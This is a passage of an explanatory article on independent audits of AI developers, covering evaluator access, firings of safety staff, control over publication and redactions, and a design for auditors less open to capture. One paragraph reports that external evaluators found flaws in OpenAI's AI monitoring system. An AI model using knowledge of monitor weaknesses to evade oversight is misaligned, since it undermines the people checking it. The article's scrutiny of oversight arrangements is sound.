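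Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet existed and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

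Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had too much control over the assessors' teams and contacts. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI's own terms support much of the objection. Some restrictions do have a good security reason, because giving an outsider every password an employee has would create another possible way in for a thief.

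The restrictions on conversation worried critics more because OpenAI had fired three safety employees in October. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company had fired them for communicating with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. No public evidence settles which account is right, but either way, current employees may be more cautious with assessors.

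OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The claim is plausible because the accord calls for an outside assessment but does not specify how deep it must be, so the November terms can satisfy the accord and still fall well short of what Altman promised.

### Who decides what to publish

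Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic disputed that description of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. If Anthropic treats Accenture as a new evaluator, it will have chosen the firm, paid it and kept the power to block its reports. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

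That right to disclose redactions is valuable, but evaluators do not always get it. METR and Redwood had it in some earlier evaluations but not in a review of OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026. OpenAI received all 61 pages of their report, while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The company could remove sensitive details, and the evaluators could not independently tell readers it had. Disclosing that a redaction exists is much less dangerous than publishing an unfixed weakness in a monitoring system, which would have been unwise.

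Apollo negotiated better terms in November. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

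Developers reasonably worry that evaluators could take secrets to a competitor. They have discussed sending an employee to watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Barring them from doing so would protect secrets but make evaluators somewhat less independent. There are few qualified evaluators, and an evaluator that could serve only one developer would depend entirely on that developer's goodwill.

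### The design least open to capture

The Gujarat experiment separated the factories from their auditors more completely than any of the American arrangements separates developers from theirs.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Who gets the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Nobody named | Developer's board committee |
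| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody named | Terms undecided when announced |
| Fathom's licensing model | Developer, from a licensed list | Probably the developer | Government, through the licence | Depends on the law |
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central fund | A second team | State regulator |

The design that leaves AI developers the least room for influence would assign auditors from a public register, pay them from a fund to which all large developers contribute, and guarantee their access by law. The auditors would give their full report to a regulator and publish their findings with every redaction marked. If an evaluator with a budget of $10 million earns $4 million from one developer, it would lose 40 per cent of its income if that developer left. If the $4 million came from the fund instead, the developer could complain but could not withdraw the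 money.

Such a system would still need a competent body to run it. CAISSI has little money, and its critics already fear political interference in its findings. Officials who controlled the assignments could send a hostile auditor to a company they disliked, which Anthropic has reason to fear after the events of June. A random draw limits that power, but there are only a handful of qualified evaluators to draw from, and one of them, METR, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

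Proper audits also take time. The evaluator SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model's biological abilities before release, but received four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators use, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. If a law had required 20 days for Astra, and SecureBio had started on the same date, the test would have ended more than three weeks later than it did. Embedded evaluators could avoid some of that delay by studying a model during training. But an evaluator who spends years with the same engineers may come to share their assumptions, and rotating evaluators would mean repeatedly teaching newcomers the company's systems.

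The loss of candour is harder to estimate. Engineers may speak less freely to an auditor who reports to the government. The nuclear industry's inspection institute similarly argued that publicity would make plant staff less willing to admit mistakes. Yet an auditor who depends on the developer may get frank answers and then hesitate to use them. Boeing's authorised representatives, for example, knew about faults in the 737 MAX that never reached the FAA. The auditors could keep employees' names and raw interview notes confidential while giving the regulator everything they learned about the danger. Employees would probably still be somewhat less candid, but the regulator would no longer need the developer's permission to hear about a serious fault.
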